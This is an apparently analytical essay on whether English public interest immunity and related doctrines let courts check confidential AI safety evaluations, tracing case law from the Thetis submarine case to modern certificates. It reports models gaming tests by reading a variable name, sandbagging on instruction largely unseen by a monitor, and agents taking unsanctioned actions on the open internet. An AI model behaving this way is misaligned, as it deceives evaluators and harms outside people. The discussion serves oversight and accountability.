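# Public interest immunity and confidential AI safety evaluations: can courts or regulators check findings the public cannot see?

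## What is withheld, who holds it and what checking it would mean

Public interest immunity (PII) is a rule of English evidence law that keeps relevant material out of a court case when the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in using the material there. Usually a minister signs a certificate describing the harm that disclosure would do, and a judge decides whether to accept the claim. One of the best-known early cases concerned the plans of a submarine. Governments and technology companies now also hold sensitive results from tests of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help somebody attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Companies cite these results when they release a model, and governments use them to make policy, but the public sees only part of them. PII is one way to handle such results in court, but it may not provide a way to check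 them.

### Inside an evaluation report

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give material help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable of the day, usually before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published alongside the model in September, is a long public example of the resulting safety documents.

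Decision-makers care most about the conclusion, which is whether the model reaches a risk threshold. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. It concluded that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to improve AI. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

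Test scores support the conclusion. Astra correctly answered 55.78% of 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A reader would want to see the tasks to judge such a score, but many are private. OpenAI ran some public benchmarks, but it also used 60 unpublished questions covering every stage of making a biological threat, and laboratory data that its scientific partners have not released.

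The report also has to describe how the testers drew out the model's abilities, which is known as elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists the usual methods: rewording the prompts, giving the model extra training, surrounding it with software tools, and breaking its safeguards. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. For some biology tests, it used a version of the model without the usual training to refuse.

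The withheld material also includes transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. If the task was to break into a web browser, the transcript of a successful attempt contains a working attack. Descriptions of weak safeguards carry a similar risk. OpenAI disclosed that it had found new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) in its own searches and had put mitigations in place, but it did not publish the jailbreaks. Its public account of Astra's safeguards summarises a fuller internal report, which informed the leadership's decision to launch.

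Redaction can remove the evidence that matters most. For the cybersecurity verdict, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the commercial product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained elevated privileges on the operating system within 12 hours. An outsider checking whether Astra belongs in the Critical category would turn first to these tests, but OpenAI withholds the product names, the detailed configurations and the mechanics of the attacks because some systems may still be unpatched. The security firm Irregular tested the same model and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. The two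 results are compatible because the targets differed.

### Who holds the results, and why they keep them back

The developer holds its own results, and outside evaluators may hold others. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines a third-party evaluation as an assessment by an organisation distinct from the model's developer. Such an organisation may still need the developer's permission to publish. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5. They worked under non-disclosure agreements before release, so they needed OpenAI's approval to publish that work, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system card. One of the nine, the nonprofit METR, published its full report. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers,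 and its own staff wrote up the findings. The Chinese developer Z.ai allowed evaluators to publish after release without asking permission.

Government institutes also hold evaluation findings. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the AI Security Institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. A regulator may also have a copy if a law or agreement entitles it to one. The Institute does not consider itself a regulator.

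The record of an outside evaluation can be split between the developer and the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how the developer wants to protect things like the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and the company's most valuable asset), while the evaluator has secrets of its own. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and looks for ways to earn their trust "without revealing our full testing methodology". Several companies told the Future of Life Institute that they kept no record of what outside evaluators typed or what the model answered. A judge who ordered a developer to produce everything it had on an outside test might therefore receive the findings without the questions or the transcripts.

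Findings are kept secret for different reasons, and some need to stay secret longer than others. Some are withheld because publishing them would be dangerous. OpenAI built three detailed scenarios of biological attack to test its safeguards and showed them only to selected third parties. That material may stay hazardous for decades, whereas naming a browser with a security flaw is much less dangerous once the manufacturer has fixed it. Secrecy also protects trade secrets, because an institute that tests an unreleased product learns things a competitor would like to know. The AI Security Institute divides its staff into need-to-know groups and gives each company, and each round of pre-release testing, a code name.

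The remaining reason for withholding material is to protect the test itself. Astra scored 100% on a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that the figure is too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one published in 2024, and used it instead. Once test material circulates, a high score may reflect memory. Keeping the questions private improves measurement, but it also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions.

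### What the UK institute publishes

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science and technology department, launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024, it set out an early policy of keeping the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and publishing "a select portion" of its results (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It would withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The Institute also said that it gave companies feedback with no warranty of accuracy, and that it did not aim to declare any system safe.

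In practice, the AI Security Institute has published a good deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, pooled results from more than 30 systems. It discloses that the biology test has over 280 open-ended questions, that human experts score about 38% on it, and that the best models now score far higher. But the questions are private, the Institute withheld the details of its high-risk tasks, and it did not set out to compare named models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the results as what systems can do in controlled tests, so they do not measure danger in the world at large.

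Reports on named models go back to late 2024, and the list in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows them becoming common during 2026. In April, for example, the Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

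The AI Security Institute has published a failure of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The Institute said it intended to have METR review the incident. Secrecy rules would not have required this much openness, and it counts against the suspicion that the Institute hides whatever embarrasses it.

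The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it cannot publish its methods or research objectives in full. Published evaluations tend to include scores and caveats but leave out sensitive tasks and hazardous output. Readers can judge whether a conclusion follows from the scores, but they mostly have to trust the scores themselves. In the United States, even the government's testing framework is secret, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A lawsuit now seeks access to it (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026).

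### The legal vocabulary

In an English civil case, each side must normally disclose the relevant documents it holds, including those that damage its own position. Public interest immunity (PII) is an exception to that duty, so it matters only once there is a court case. A journalist's request to a public body for an evaluation report falls under freedom-of-information rules instead.

Courts can restrict who hears evidence in several ways, and each excludes different people. A hearing in camera excludes the public, but the parties may stay and hear the evidence. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2008 that the murder trial of Wang Yam could be fair even with some or all of it in camera. A party claiming PII sometimes argues its claim before the judge at a hearing without the other party present. If the claim succeeds, neither side can use the material in the case.

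A closed material procedure (CMP) has nearly the opposite effect. The judge uses the secret evidence to decide the case, although one party never sees it. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, reads the evidence and argues for the excluded party, but cannot freely discuss it with them.

The public may learn little about even a straightforward public interest immunity claim. In *Lt Col Ian Foxley v Ministry of Defence & Ors* (2026), the judge granted the government's claim in full but declined to give detailed reasons in open court. The judge was satisfied that the material was relevant, that disclosing it carried a real risk of serious harm, and that the balance firmly favoured withholding it. Before announcing the decision, the judge held a brief closed session solely to check that the short public reasons would not themselves cause a problem.

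In England, judicial review is a court's review of whether a public body acted lawfully, which means that it stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a decision that a rational authority could reach. The judge does not ask whether the decision was the best one. A court that finds a decision unlawful will often cancel it and send the matter back for the public body to decide again. A newcomer might think the term also covers a judge's private reading of secret documents, but lawyers call that inspection.

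### Three questions about a secret finding

If a government holds an unpublished finding that a model falls below some danger threshold, three questions arise, and answering one does not settle the others: whether the government may withhold the finding, whether the finding is correct, and, if a minister relied on it, whether the minister's decision was lawful.

PII deals with the first problem, and AI researchers have begun to sketch their own procedures for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes that a committee decide on each restriction and record it in a public log, listing the kinds of material withheld, the members who signed and a review date, so that others can contest it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*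 (2026) makes a more modest recommendation, that developers describe what they have cut. The committee's log entry resembles a minister's PII certificate in that somebody signs for the secrecy. But a minister who claims PII has to persuade a judge, whereas the committee includes the study's lead researcher.

Correctness is harder to check, and the Astra results show how a finding can be wrong without anybody lying. On the 60 private questions about biological threats, OpenAI used a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63.33% correctly but also refused many questions, and the same set of answers scored 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. In another test, which OpenAI has now retired, some interim versions of Astra worked out how many correct answers to look for from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true".

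The model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers on one set of questions. A judge who reads a report to decide whether publication would be dangerous has no reason to look for such problems, and would probably not recognise them. Verification, meaning an independent check that the result is accurate and supports the conclusion, requires technical skill and access to the tests and often to the model.

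Judicial review addresses the third question, and the answer to the second does not settle it. A minister may act lawfully on a finding that later proves false, if relying on it was reasonable at the time. Exceeding the powers that Parliament gave is unlawful even if the finding is accurate. A claimant also needs a public decision to challenge. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it was not responsible for companies' decisions to release their models, so the claimant would need to find some other official act that relied on the secret result.

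Applying PII to AI evaluations is an argument by analogy. There seems to be no published judgment or article that does it directly, but this is weak evidence that no court has, because judges may give as few public reasons as the judge did in *Lt Col Ian Foxley v Ministry of Defence & Ors*. The nearest proposal may be *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which argues that courts should ask whether an agency put its AI systems through rigorous technical audits, rather than defer to the agency's expertise on AI or try to assess the algorithms themselves. That proposal concerns AI that government itself uses. A court extending it to a secret test of a private company's model would need some way to satisfy itself that the audit was rigorous, even though the public, and perhaps the claimant, could not read it.

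## The minister's certificate and how its power changed

Between 1942 and 1968, an English judge who received a minister's objection in the proper form had to keep the document out of the case. The courts then took over the final decision, and in 1994 they gave ministers more freedom to disclose. Ministers still sign certificates, but these can now be contested before a judge.

### The submarine plans

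In *Duncan v Cammell Laird*, relatives of the crew who died when the experimental submarine HMS Thetis sank during diving trials sued its builders, Cammell Laird. They wanted documents about the submarine's construction, but the company objected on the government's instructions, and a minister swore that disclosure would be against the public interest, according to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Duncan and Another v. Cammell Laird & Co., Ltd* (1942). The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the objection and said that judges could not question a claim made in proper form. The relatives continued without the plans. When the case returned to the Lords in 1945, it concerned a torpedo-tube test-cock blocked with paint, according to ICLR's *Woods Appellant and Duncan and Others Respondents* (1946).

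In a passage from his leading speech in 1942, reproduced in *Duncan v Cammell, Laird and Company Limited (Discovery)*, Viscount Simon warned ministers not to object merely because they did "not want to have the documents produced". They should object only if disclosure would damage the public interest. But because judges could not question the objection, they could not tell whether the minister had followed this advice.

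Simon allowed two kinds of claim. In a contents claim, the minister objects to disclosing a document because of what it contains, such as the design of a submarine in wartime. In a class claim, the minister objects because the document belongs to a type that the government always keeps secret, even if this one is harmless. If a minister withheld the transcript of an AI model breaking into a browser because it contained a working attack, that would be a contents claim. Withholding every letter between a testing institute and a developer, whatever the letters said, would be a class claim.

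Few people objected to the result in the Thetis case, but class claims soon became unpopular. Arvind and Stirton (2021), in *Legitimacy and the Courts*, used government archives to reconstruct the government's side. They found that most of the documents in class claims contained nothing objectionable. The government usually defended the claims on grounds of candour, arguing that officials would stop writing frankly if they thought a court might one day read their work. One official argued in 1956 that the writer of such a document must know "when he puts pen to paper" that nobody will ever disclose it. On that reasoning, the government could not make an exception for a deserving litigant, because a single exception would leave every other official unsure whether their own documents would stay secret.

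### Life under the conclusive certificate

The government defended the rule by arguing that ministers knew things judges did not. In a Lords debate (Hansard, 1947), the rule's defender quoted an older judgment that those responsible for national security must be the sole judges of what it requires. Civil servants added that a judge would answer to nobody for striking the wrong balance, while a minister would have to answer to Parliament.

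In practice, ministers often did not exercise their own judgment. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, told his colleagues in 1947 to consider each claim personally and with great care. Arvind and Stirton found that departments knew they were falling short of this. The departments also wrote certificates so general that a reader could not tell which class of document was at issue.

The rule harmed litigants. A prisoner attacked by a fellow inmate sued the prison authorities, arguing that they knew or should have known the inmate was dangerous. The government withheld the medical and official reports on the attacker, and the prisoner lost. According to an MP's account in Hansard (1956), the judge confessed to "an uneasy feeling that justice had not been done".

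Officials could be more considerate than such cases suggest. In a dispute over land in Stockport, they learned from a confidential report that an inspector had spoken privately to the local fire chief after the public inquiry closed. The owners did not know this, but the government conceded the case while keeping the report secret. Arvind and Stirton give this as an example of how departments softened the rule, and the right side won. But the owners had to rely on their opponent to notice the problem and admit it.

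Some evidence supported the candour argument. In 1955, officials asked ICI and Unilever how they coped with having to disclose their papers in litigation, and learned that engineers no longer wrote down their views on the likely causes of accidents, for fear of embarrassment in court. This evidence came from a few conversations with companies that had their own reasons to dislike disclosure, but the worry is reasonable and would apply equally to people who write frank reports on an AI model's weaknesses.

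A committee of officials considered withholding only opinions and releasing the facts. It dropped the idea, partly because a department that released a document once would struggle to defend withholding a similar one later. The rule did not apply in Scotland, where the Lords held in 1956 that a minister's certificate did not bind the courts.

### Conway v Rimmer

Michael Conway was a probationary police constable in Cheshire whose superintendent, Thomas Rimmer, recommended prosecuting him for theft. A court acquitted him, but the force dismissed him on the basis of a probationary report. Conway sued Rimmer for malicious prosecution and asked for the reports on his probation and the one recommending the prosecution. The Home Secretary made a class claim over the reports. A district registrar ordered disclosure, but the High Court reversed that order. The Court of Appeal, with Lord Denning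 dissenting, upheld the reversal because it considered itself bound by the 1942 decision.

Arvind and Stirton quote an internal government note calling the final appeal "an exceedingly good case to fight", and the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, predicted that the Lords would confirm the existing law. Instead, in February 1968, the Lords overruled *Duncan v Cammell Laird* by four to one. The fifth judge, Lord Upjohn, agreed that Conway should win but would not have overruled the older case.

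Lord Reid reasoned that the public interest in secrecy conflicted with the public interest in the proper administration of justice, and that the court had to weigh them because a minister had no duty to do so. He was unimpressed by the argument that disclosure would make officials less candid. He thought cabinet minutes deserved protection because early release would stir up ill-informed criticism of the government, but that routine reports on a trainee constable raised no such danger. The judges then read the disputed documents themselves, found nothing whose release would harm the Cheshire police or the wider public, and ordered disclosure. Conway later lost at trial.

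Lord Reid thought it would very rarely be proper to question a minister's view that a document's contents were harmful. The extracts in *Crown Privilege for Documents held by the Police* add that the minister must prevail if the reasons are "of a character which judicial experience is not competent to weigh". Judges know a good deal about whether people write less frankly when they fear a lawsuit, but probably much less about whether a page of test results would help somebody build a pathogen. Although *Conway v Rimmer* gave courts the final decision on disclosing AI evaluations, as with other documents, they would therefore have the least reason to disagree with the minister about the most dangerous technical material.

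Class claims survived, and the government's lawyers tried to preserve as much of the old practice as the judgment allowed. According to Arvind and Stirton, class and candour remained central to departmental practice until the mid-1990s.

### Matrix Churchill and the duty to claim

The courts later dropped the name Crown privilege, because a privilege can be waived, and described a minister who claims immunity as performing a duty. By the early 1990s, government lawyers took this to mean that the minister had to put the claim to the court for any document in a recognised class, whatever the minister personally thought about disclosure, unless a court would be bound to order disclosure on any view. The prime minister, John Major, said in Hansard (1993) that claiming immunity was "an obligation, not a privilege".

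Major was defending the government's conduct in the Matrix Churchill case. Matrix Churchill was a British company that exported machine tools to Iraq, and customs authorities prosecuted three of its executives for breaching export controls. The tools had civilian uses but could also make military equipment. Oxford University Press's *The Scott Report* explains that the executives argued that the government had known all along and that they had been supplying information to the security services. Ministers signed certificates to withhold documents that supported this defence.

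Michael Heseltine, the trade minister, balked at signing the certificate. The Irish Times' *Sir Nicholas Lyell* reports that he told Lyell, the Attorney General, that "no rational person" would think the documents should stay secret. Lyell advised him that he had to sign regardless. According to Lyell's *Why I have done nothing wrong* (1996), officials then redrafted the certificate to emphasise that Heseltine was only doing his duty and was leaving the decision to the judge. Heseltine signed although he thought at least some of the documents should be disclosed, so a certificate under the old rule could mislead anyone who took it as the minister's own opinion.

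Judge Smedley read the papers. He agreed that the ministers had made their claims properly, but he ordered disclosure of the documents containing advice to ministers. At first he withheld the national security documents because they did not seem relevant. Counsel for one defendant, Paul Henderson, then revealed more of the defence, including Henderson's claim to have been an agent of the intelligence services. The Attorney General told MPs that the judge reread the documents and changed his mind the next day (Hansard, 1996). The judge could now assess their relevance against a fuller account of the defence.

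The trial ran for nearly four more weeks after the judge overruled the certificates, although many accounts say that it collapsed at that point. It ended in November 1992 after a former minister, Alan Clark, gave evidence under cross-examination that was inconsistent with an earlier written statement, as Hansard (1992) records. The prosecution then stopped seeking convictions.

Major set up an inquiry under a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, which reported in February 1996. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) collected its findings, mostly in Scott's own words. Scott held that the supposed duty to sign had "no sound legal foundation" and that these claims should have had no place in a criminal trial. Apart from Heseltine, the ministers who signed had not considered that the documents were relevant to a pending prosecution.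 One certificate would also have stopped Henderson from giving evidence about his work for the intelligence agencies, unless the judge ruled otherwise. A junior Foreign Office minister had suggested that the damage described in his certificate could include "unquantifiably small" damage, a suggestion Scott called "risible".

Lyell replied that he had followed the law as lawyers then understood it. Three leading lawyers had advised the government in 1990 that immunity applied in criminal cases and that ministers had a duty to claim it. All six serving or retired Law Lords who spoke in the parliamentary debate agreed with Lyell. Scott himself later accepted that there might be some truth in the charge that he had confused what the law was with what it ought to have been. His criticism is therefore open to doubt on the state of the law in 1992, but his complaint that ministers signed without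 thinking about the defendants does not depend on what the law was.

### What Wiley changed

The Lords had changed the law by the time Scott reported. *R v Chief Constable of West Midlands Police, ex parte Wiley*, decided in July 1994, concerned complaints against the police. Earlier cases had given class immunity to documents produced in investigations of these complaints. Statewatch's *Pii and police complaints* (1994) notes that people refused to cooperate with the investigation of their own complaints because they would not be able to see a copy of their statement when they sued. The Lords abolished that class immunity, and Lord Woolf said that anyone who wanted a new class would need clear and compelling evidence that it was necessary.

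His guidance on ministers went beyond the police documents. A minister who concludes that disclosure would serve the public better than secrecy may now disclose without claiming immunity or asking the court first. Heseltine could have done this if the rule had existed in 1992. Lyell told the Commons that a rerun of the trial would probably involve far fewer documents. He also pointed out that, among those who claim immunity, only ministers had this new freedom.

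*Wiley* left ministers free to disclose relevant material, but a minister who wants to withhold it still has to persuade the court. Lord Woolf said that the courts must have "final responsibility for deciding what evidence should be available" to them. The UK Supreme Court repeated the point in *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (Lord Sales and Lord Stephens, 2025), a Northern Irish case about a secret police file.

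Courts defer more to a minister who sees no need for secrecy than to one who claims it, because only the second case requires balancing. The minister is usually the person best placed to say how secrecy protects the public. If the minister sees no sufficient reason for it, the court has nothing to weigh against the needs of justice and will normally accept that conclusion. If the minister does see a reason, the court will normally accept the minister's assessment of the harm, but it decides for itself whether that harm matters more than the fair conduct of the case, for which judges are responsible.

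Ministers still have a duty to claim immunity after *Wiley*. Lord Sales and Lord Stephens describe immunity as a rule of law that leaves no element of choice, so evidence must be excluded if the public interest requires it. But the minister's duty now arises at a later stage. Under the older view, a document's membership of a class was enough to trigger it. A minister now considers both sides first, and has to claim immunity only if the case for secrecy still seems stronger.

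Lord Woolf left an exception for documents outside the minister's own area of responsibility. The science secretary, whose department includes the AI Security Institute, could presumably release one of the institute's evaluations for use in a lawsuit. If part of the evaluation came from the intelligence agencies, a court might want to hear from the minister responsible for them.

### The government gives up class claims

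In December 1996, the government announced that it would stop dividing claims into class and contents. The Lord Chancellor told peers that ministers would claim immunity only if they believed that disclosing a document would cause "real damage or harm" to the public interest (Hansard, 1996). They would no longer protect internal advice or national security material merely because of the kind of document it was. The court remained "always the final arbiter", and certificates would describe the document and the likely damage in more detail, unless the description would itself cause the damage.

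This promise concerned ministers' behaviour and did not change the law. Lord Irvine, replying for the opposition, noted that since *Wiley* the Court of Appeal had accepted a police force's class claim for the reports of officers who investigate complaints, on the old ground of candour. The promise did not bind the police or other public bodies, nor did it rule out class reasoning by ministers. The Attorney General told MPs that such reasoning might still operate in some claims, but that the certificate would then have to explain it.

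The harm did not have to be immediate or concern national security. The Lord Chancellor's examples included long-term damage to a regulatory process. A minister could therefore argue that companies would stop showing their models to government testers if the results came out in court. This is close to the old argument about candour, but since 1996 the minister has had to explain why releasing the particular document would have that effect. The Labour government that took office in 1997 kept the policy (Hansard, 1997).

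### A certificate from 2024

The case before Lord Sales and Lord Stephens shows what a certificate now contains. In April 1994, gunmen came through a hole in one of the barriers that separate Catholic and Protestant neighbourhoods in Belfast and killed Liam Paul Thompson. His family suspected that the police had known about the danger. Almost thirty years later, the police gave six folders of documents to the coroner holding an inquest into his death. Inquests in Northern Ireland follow the same immunity rules as its civil courts.

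The police held the documents, and in January 2024 the Chief Constable asked the government for a certificate, stating that disclosure would create a real risk of serious harm. Steve Baker, a junior minister acting for the Northern Ireland Secretary, signed one on 5 February. It covered the six folders and any evidence about the matters in them, so that witnesses could not reveal what the documents would have shown when they testified.

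Baker first had to decide whether the documents were relevant to the inquest, a test that is easy to meet. He found that they were relevant or potentially relevant. If they had not been, the coroner would have had no use for them and Baker would not have needed to claim immunity.

Disclosure also had to carry a real risk of seriously damaging an important public interest, and most of Baker's reasoning reported in the judgment is about this. He described the continuing threat from terrorist groups in Northern Ireland, which increasingly saw police work as a danger to their activities and were determined to undermine it. If they learned how the police gathered intelligence, they could take countermeasures. Disclosure might also endanger informers or discourage others from coming forward. He concluded that disclosure would create a real risk of serious harm to national security.

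Finally, the minister weighed the competing interests himself, which ministers did not have to do under the older view. Baker wrote that the material was sensitive and that its release would be "particularly damaging to the public interest". He was satisfied that the balance favoured withholding it. The judgment includes little else of his reasoning, and nothing on how much the inquest needed the documents. The coroner later called the withheld information centrally important and said she could not conduct a proper investigation without it.

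A separate document, the sensitive schedule, set out the particular information and "the precise harm that its disclosure would cause". It was highly classified, and only the coroner could consider it. The family therefore knew the general case for secrecy but could not see how it applied to any page. When a seventh folder turned up, Baker signed a supplementary certificate on 19 February that adopted his earlier reasoning and attached a new schedule.

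Baker never had to say whether the documents were accurate. A minister who certified an AI evaluation would not have to either, because publishing a working attack is dangerous whether or not the evaluation's score is correct.

The coroner upheld the claims but wanted to release a short gist of the seventh folder, which the Supreme Court eventually forbade. During that dispute, an officer of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, swore a statement in support of secrecy without having read the folder. The officer's reasons were theoretical and general, and the government conceded that it could and should have given more detail. Lord Sales and Lord Stephens said that a certificate must relate its general points to the particular case, since otherwise the evidence may become "purely formulaic". By that standard, a minister who wanted to keep an AI evaluation secret would have to explain how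 that particular report would help hackers, not just that technical information helps them. Much of the explanation would probably go into a schedule that the other side could not read.

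## When the judge reads the documents and how the balance is struck

Whether a judge reads the documents behind a certificate depends on the kind of case. In civil cases, English judges can uphold a claim to secrecy without reading the documents. In criminal cases they have to study them in detail, and a coroner normally has them already. In all three, the court almost always accepts the minister's view of the harm disclosure would cause, then decides for itself whether that harm outweighs the need for the evidence.

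### Civil cases

In January 1975, the Bank of England rescued Burmah Oil from collapse. Under the deal, which the government directed, the Bank bought nearly 78 million of Burmah's shares in British Petroleum for about £179 million. Burmah later sued to get them back at the same price, arguing that the sale was unconscionable. *Burmah Oil Company Ltd v Governor and Company* (1979), decided by the House of Lords, concerned 62 documents that the Bank withheld on the government's instructions. A Treasury minister certified that he had read them all. Some recorded how the government made policy on the rescue, and others contained commercial information that businesses had supplied in confidence.

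The trial judge upheld the claim without looking at any of the documents. By the time the case reached the Lords, Burmah wanted only ten, all of them about policy, so the Lords did not have to rule on the companies' confidences. Four of the five judges chose to read the ten because they could not otherwise tell whether the balance favoured disclosure. Lord Wilberforce would have refused to look. After reading them, the Lords still kept them secret. Lord Salmon and Lord Edmund-Davies found nothing in them that a fair trial required, while Lord Scarman thought them relevant but not important enough to override the government's objections.

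A judge can read a document without being committed to releasing it. Lord Keith saw no harm in a judge reading documents privately "in cases responsibly regarded by the court as doubtful", according to the extracts in *Burmah Oil Ltd v Governor and Company of the Bank of England*. Lord Edmund-Davies added that a judge should not take "a peep" on behalf of a party who is only fishing for something useful.

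The Lords tightened that condition in 1983, when airlines challenging the landing charges at Heathrow asked for ministers' papers. This time the judges declined to read them, but they disagreed about the test, as the case note *Air Canada v Secretary of State for Trade* explains. The majority held that documents must appear likely to help the party asking for them before a court reads them. The minority would have read documents that seemed likely to help either side. Floissac (1996), in *Tele-Art Inc. and Elmer Yuen v Ming Kown Koch*, quotes Lord Fraser's version of the majority test at length. It requires that the documents probably give "substantial support" to the party's argument on an issue in the case, and that the party might be unable to present its case properly without them.

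This test is hard to meet for somebody who has not seen the documents. A company suing an AI developer after a cyberattack would struggle to show that an unpublished evaluation probably supported its case. A published summary of the evaluation might give it enough evidence, since Lord Wilberforce required some concrete ground for belief, not proof.

Under the majority's test, a judge may also leave a document unread even if it would settle the facts. Lord Wilberforce accepted this, saying that the court's job was to do justice between the parties on the evidence available and that it had no "higher or additional duty to ascertain some independent truth". Lord Scarman thought a document necessary if it would substantially help the court to find the facts. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Carey v. Ontario et al* (1986) is closer to Lord Scarman's view, because it allows production of documents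 that might assist any party. Anyone who wants a court to check whether a secret evaluation is correct would do better under the Canadian rule.

In English civil cases, a judge need not read the documents if there is no doubt that secrecy should prevail, and may refuse to read them even when in doubt if the party asking cannot show that they would probably help. Lawyers sometimes summarise the position as inspection only when in doubt, which is true but omits the second ground for refusal.

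### The American rule and the Waycross crash

American judges have gone further in upholding secrecy claims without reading the documents. On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three crew members who survived.

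According to *Herring v. United States of America* (Aldisert, 2005), the head of the Air Force then claimed privilege, and its chief lawyer swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security. The government offered to let the widows question the survivors, though not about classified matters. The trial judge ordered the government to let the court read the documents and decide whether they were privileged. The government refused, so the judge treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages.

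The US Supreme Court overturned that result without reading the report. *United States v. Reynolds et al* (Vinson, 1953) held that if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, a court should not insist on seeing the evidence, even in private. A litigant's need for the evidence affects how hard the court questions the claim of privilege. But once the court is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even the strongest need cannot overcome the privilege, so the Wiley balance has no equivalent here. The widows settled for 75% of the original award.

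In 2000, the daughter of one of the engineers discovered that the government had declassified the accident papers. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003), they ran to more than 250 pages and attributed the accident to poor maintenance and training. The Supreme Court had inferred from the Air Force's sworn statement that the report might well mention the secret equipment. Inside the Air Force (2003) reported that the families said it did not. Fisher (2008) told the US Senate that the papers held no state secrets and that the Court had "allowed itself to be misled".

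The families sued again, this time alleging fraud on the court, and lost. Aldisert held that the original claim could truthfully be read as covering the workings of the B-29 as well as the secret equipment. He also noted that the report named the electronics squadron in charge of the project and disclosed that the mission needed a bomber that could fly at 20,000 feet or above. He doubted that anyone could now say which details would have interested a Soviet spy. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, government lawyers similarly argued that papers that look trivial today may have been sensitive half a century ago.

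Saying that the government invented a secret is therefore too simple. But the justices upheld its claim without knowing what the report contained, and the families did not find out for almost fifty years. A judge who had read the report could have considered whether to give the widows the pages on maintenance and withhold the details of the mission. A judge could face the same question with an AI evaluation that described a working attack on one page and a scoring error on another.

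### Criminal trials

English criminal judges have to read the material. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. H* (2004), in which the police had watched two men, H and C, and charged them with conspiring to supply heroin. H said an officer was lying about a package, and both men asked for the records of the surveillance operation. The prosecution claimed immunity for some of its material and gave the judge two large files the day before the hearing.

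The judge gave them "only a very perfunctory perusal" and then decided that fairness required special counsel, meaning a special advocate for the defence. The Lords held that this decision came too early, because the judge could not know whether special counsel was needed until he had studied the files. They set out seven questions for a court to work through:

1. What is the material? The court must consider it in detail.
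2. Might it weaken the prosecution's case or strengthen the defence's? If not, the prosecution can keep it back.
3. Would full disclosure carry a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest? If not, the court should order it.
4. Can the court protect both the defendant and the public interest with something less than full disclosure? The prosecution might admit the point that the defence wants to prove, or the judge might approve a summary or an edited document.
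5. Does the proposed restriction withhold as little as possible?
6. Would it make the trial as a whole unfair? If so, the court must order more disclosure, even if the prosecution then drops the case.
7. Does the answer to the sixth question remain correct as the trial goes on?

Under the sixth question, a criminal court must not let a trial continue if withholding evidence would make it unfair, however dangerous disclosure might be. The prosecution can then keep the evidence secret only by abandoning the case. Civil litigants lack this protection and may lose because the court has excluded evidence that would have helped them. Matrix Churchill illustrates the last question, because the judge changed his mind about the intelligence papers after hearing more of the defence.

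Suppose a defendant charged with hacking says an AI agent attacked the victim without instructions, and the prosecution holds a secret evaluation in which the same model did this. The judge would have to read the evaluation. A short admission by the prosecution that the model had behaved this way in tests might be enough for the defence. If the trial would still be unfair, the prosecution would have to disclose more or drop the case.

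The system still depends on the prosecution to recognise which material helps the defence. The House of Lords said that prosecutors should not bring neutral material, or material that damages the defendant, to the court. They should ask for a ruling only in truly borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the material helps the defence. A prosecutor who did not understand an evaluation could wrongly decide that it did not help the defence, and no judge would then read it.

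### The Thompson inquest

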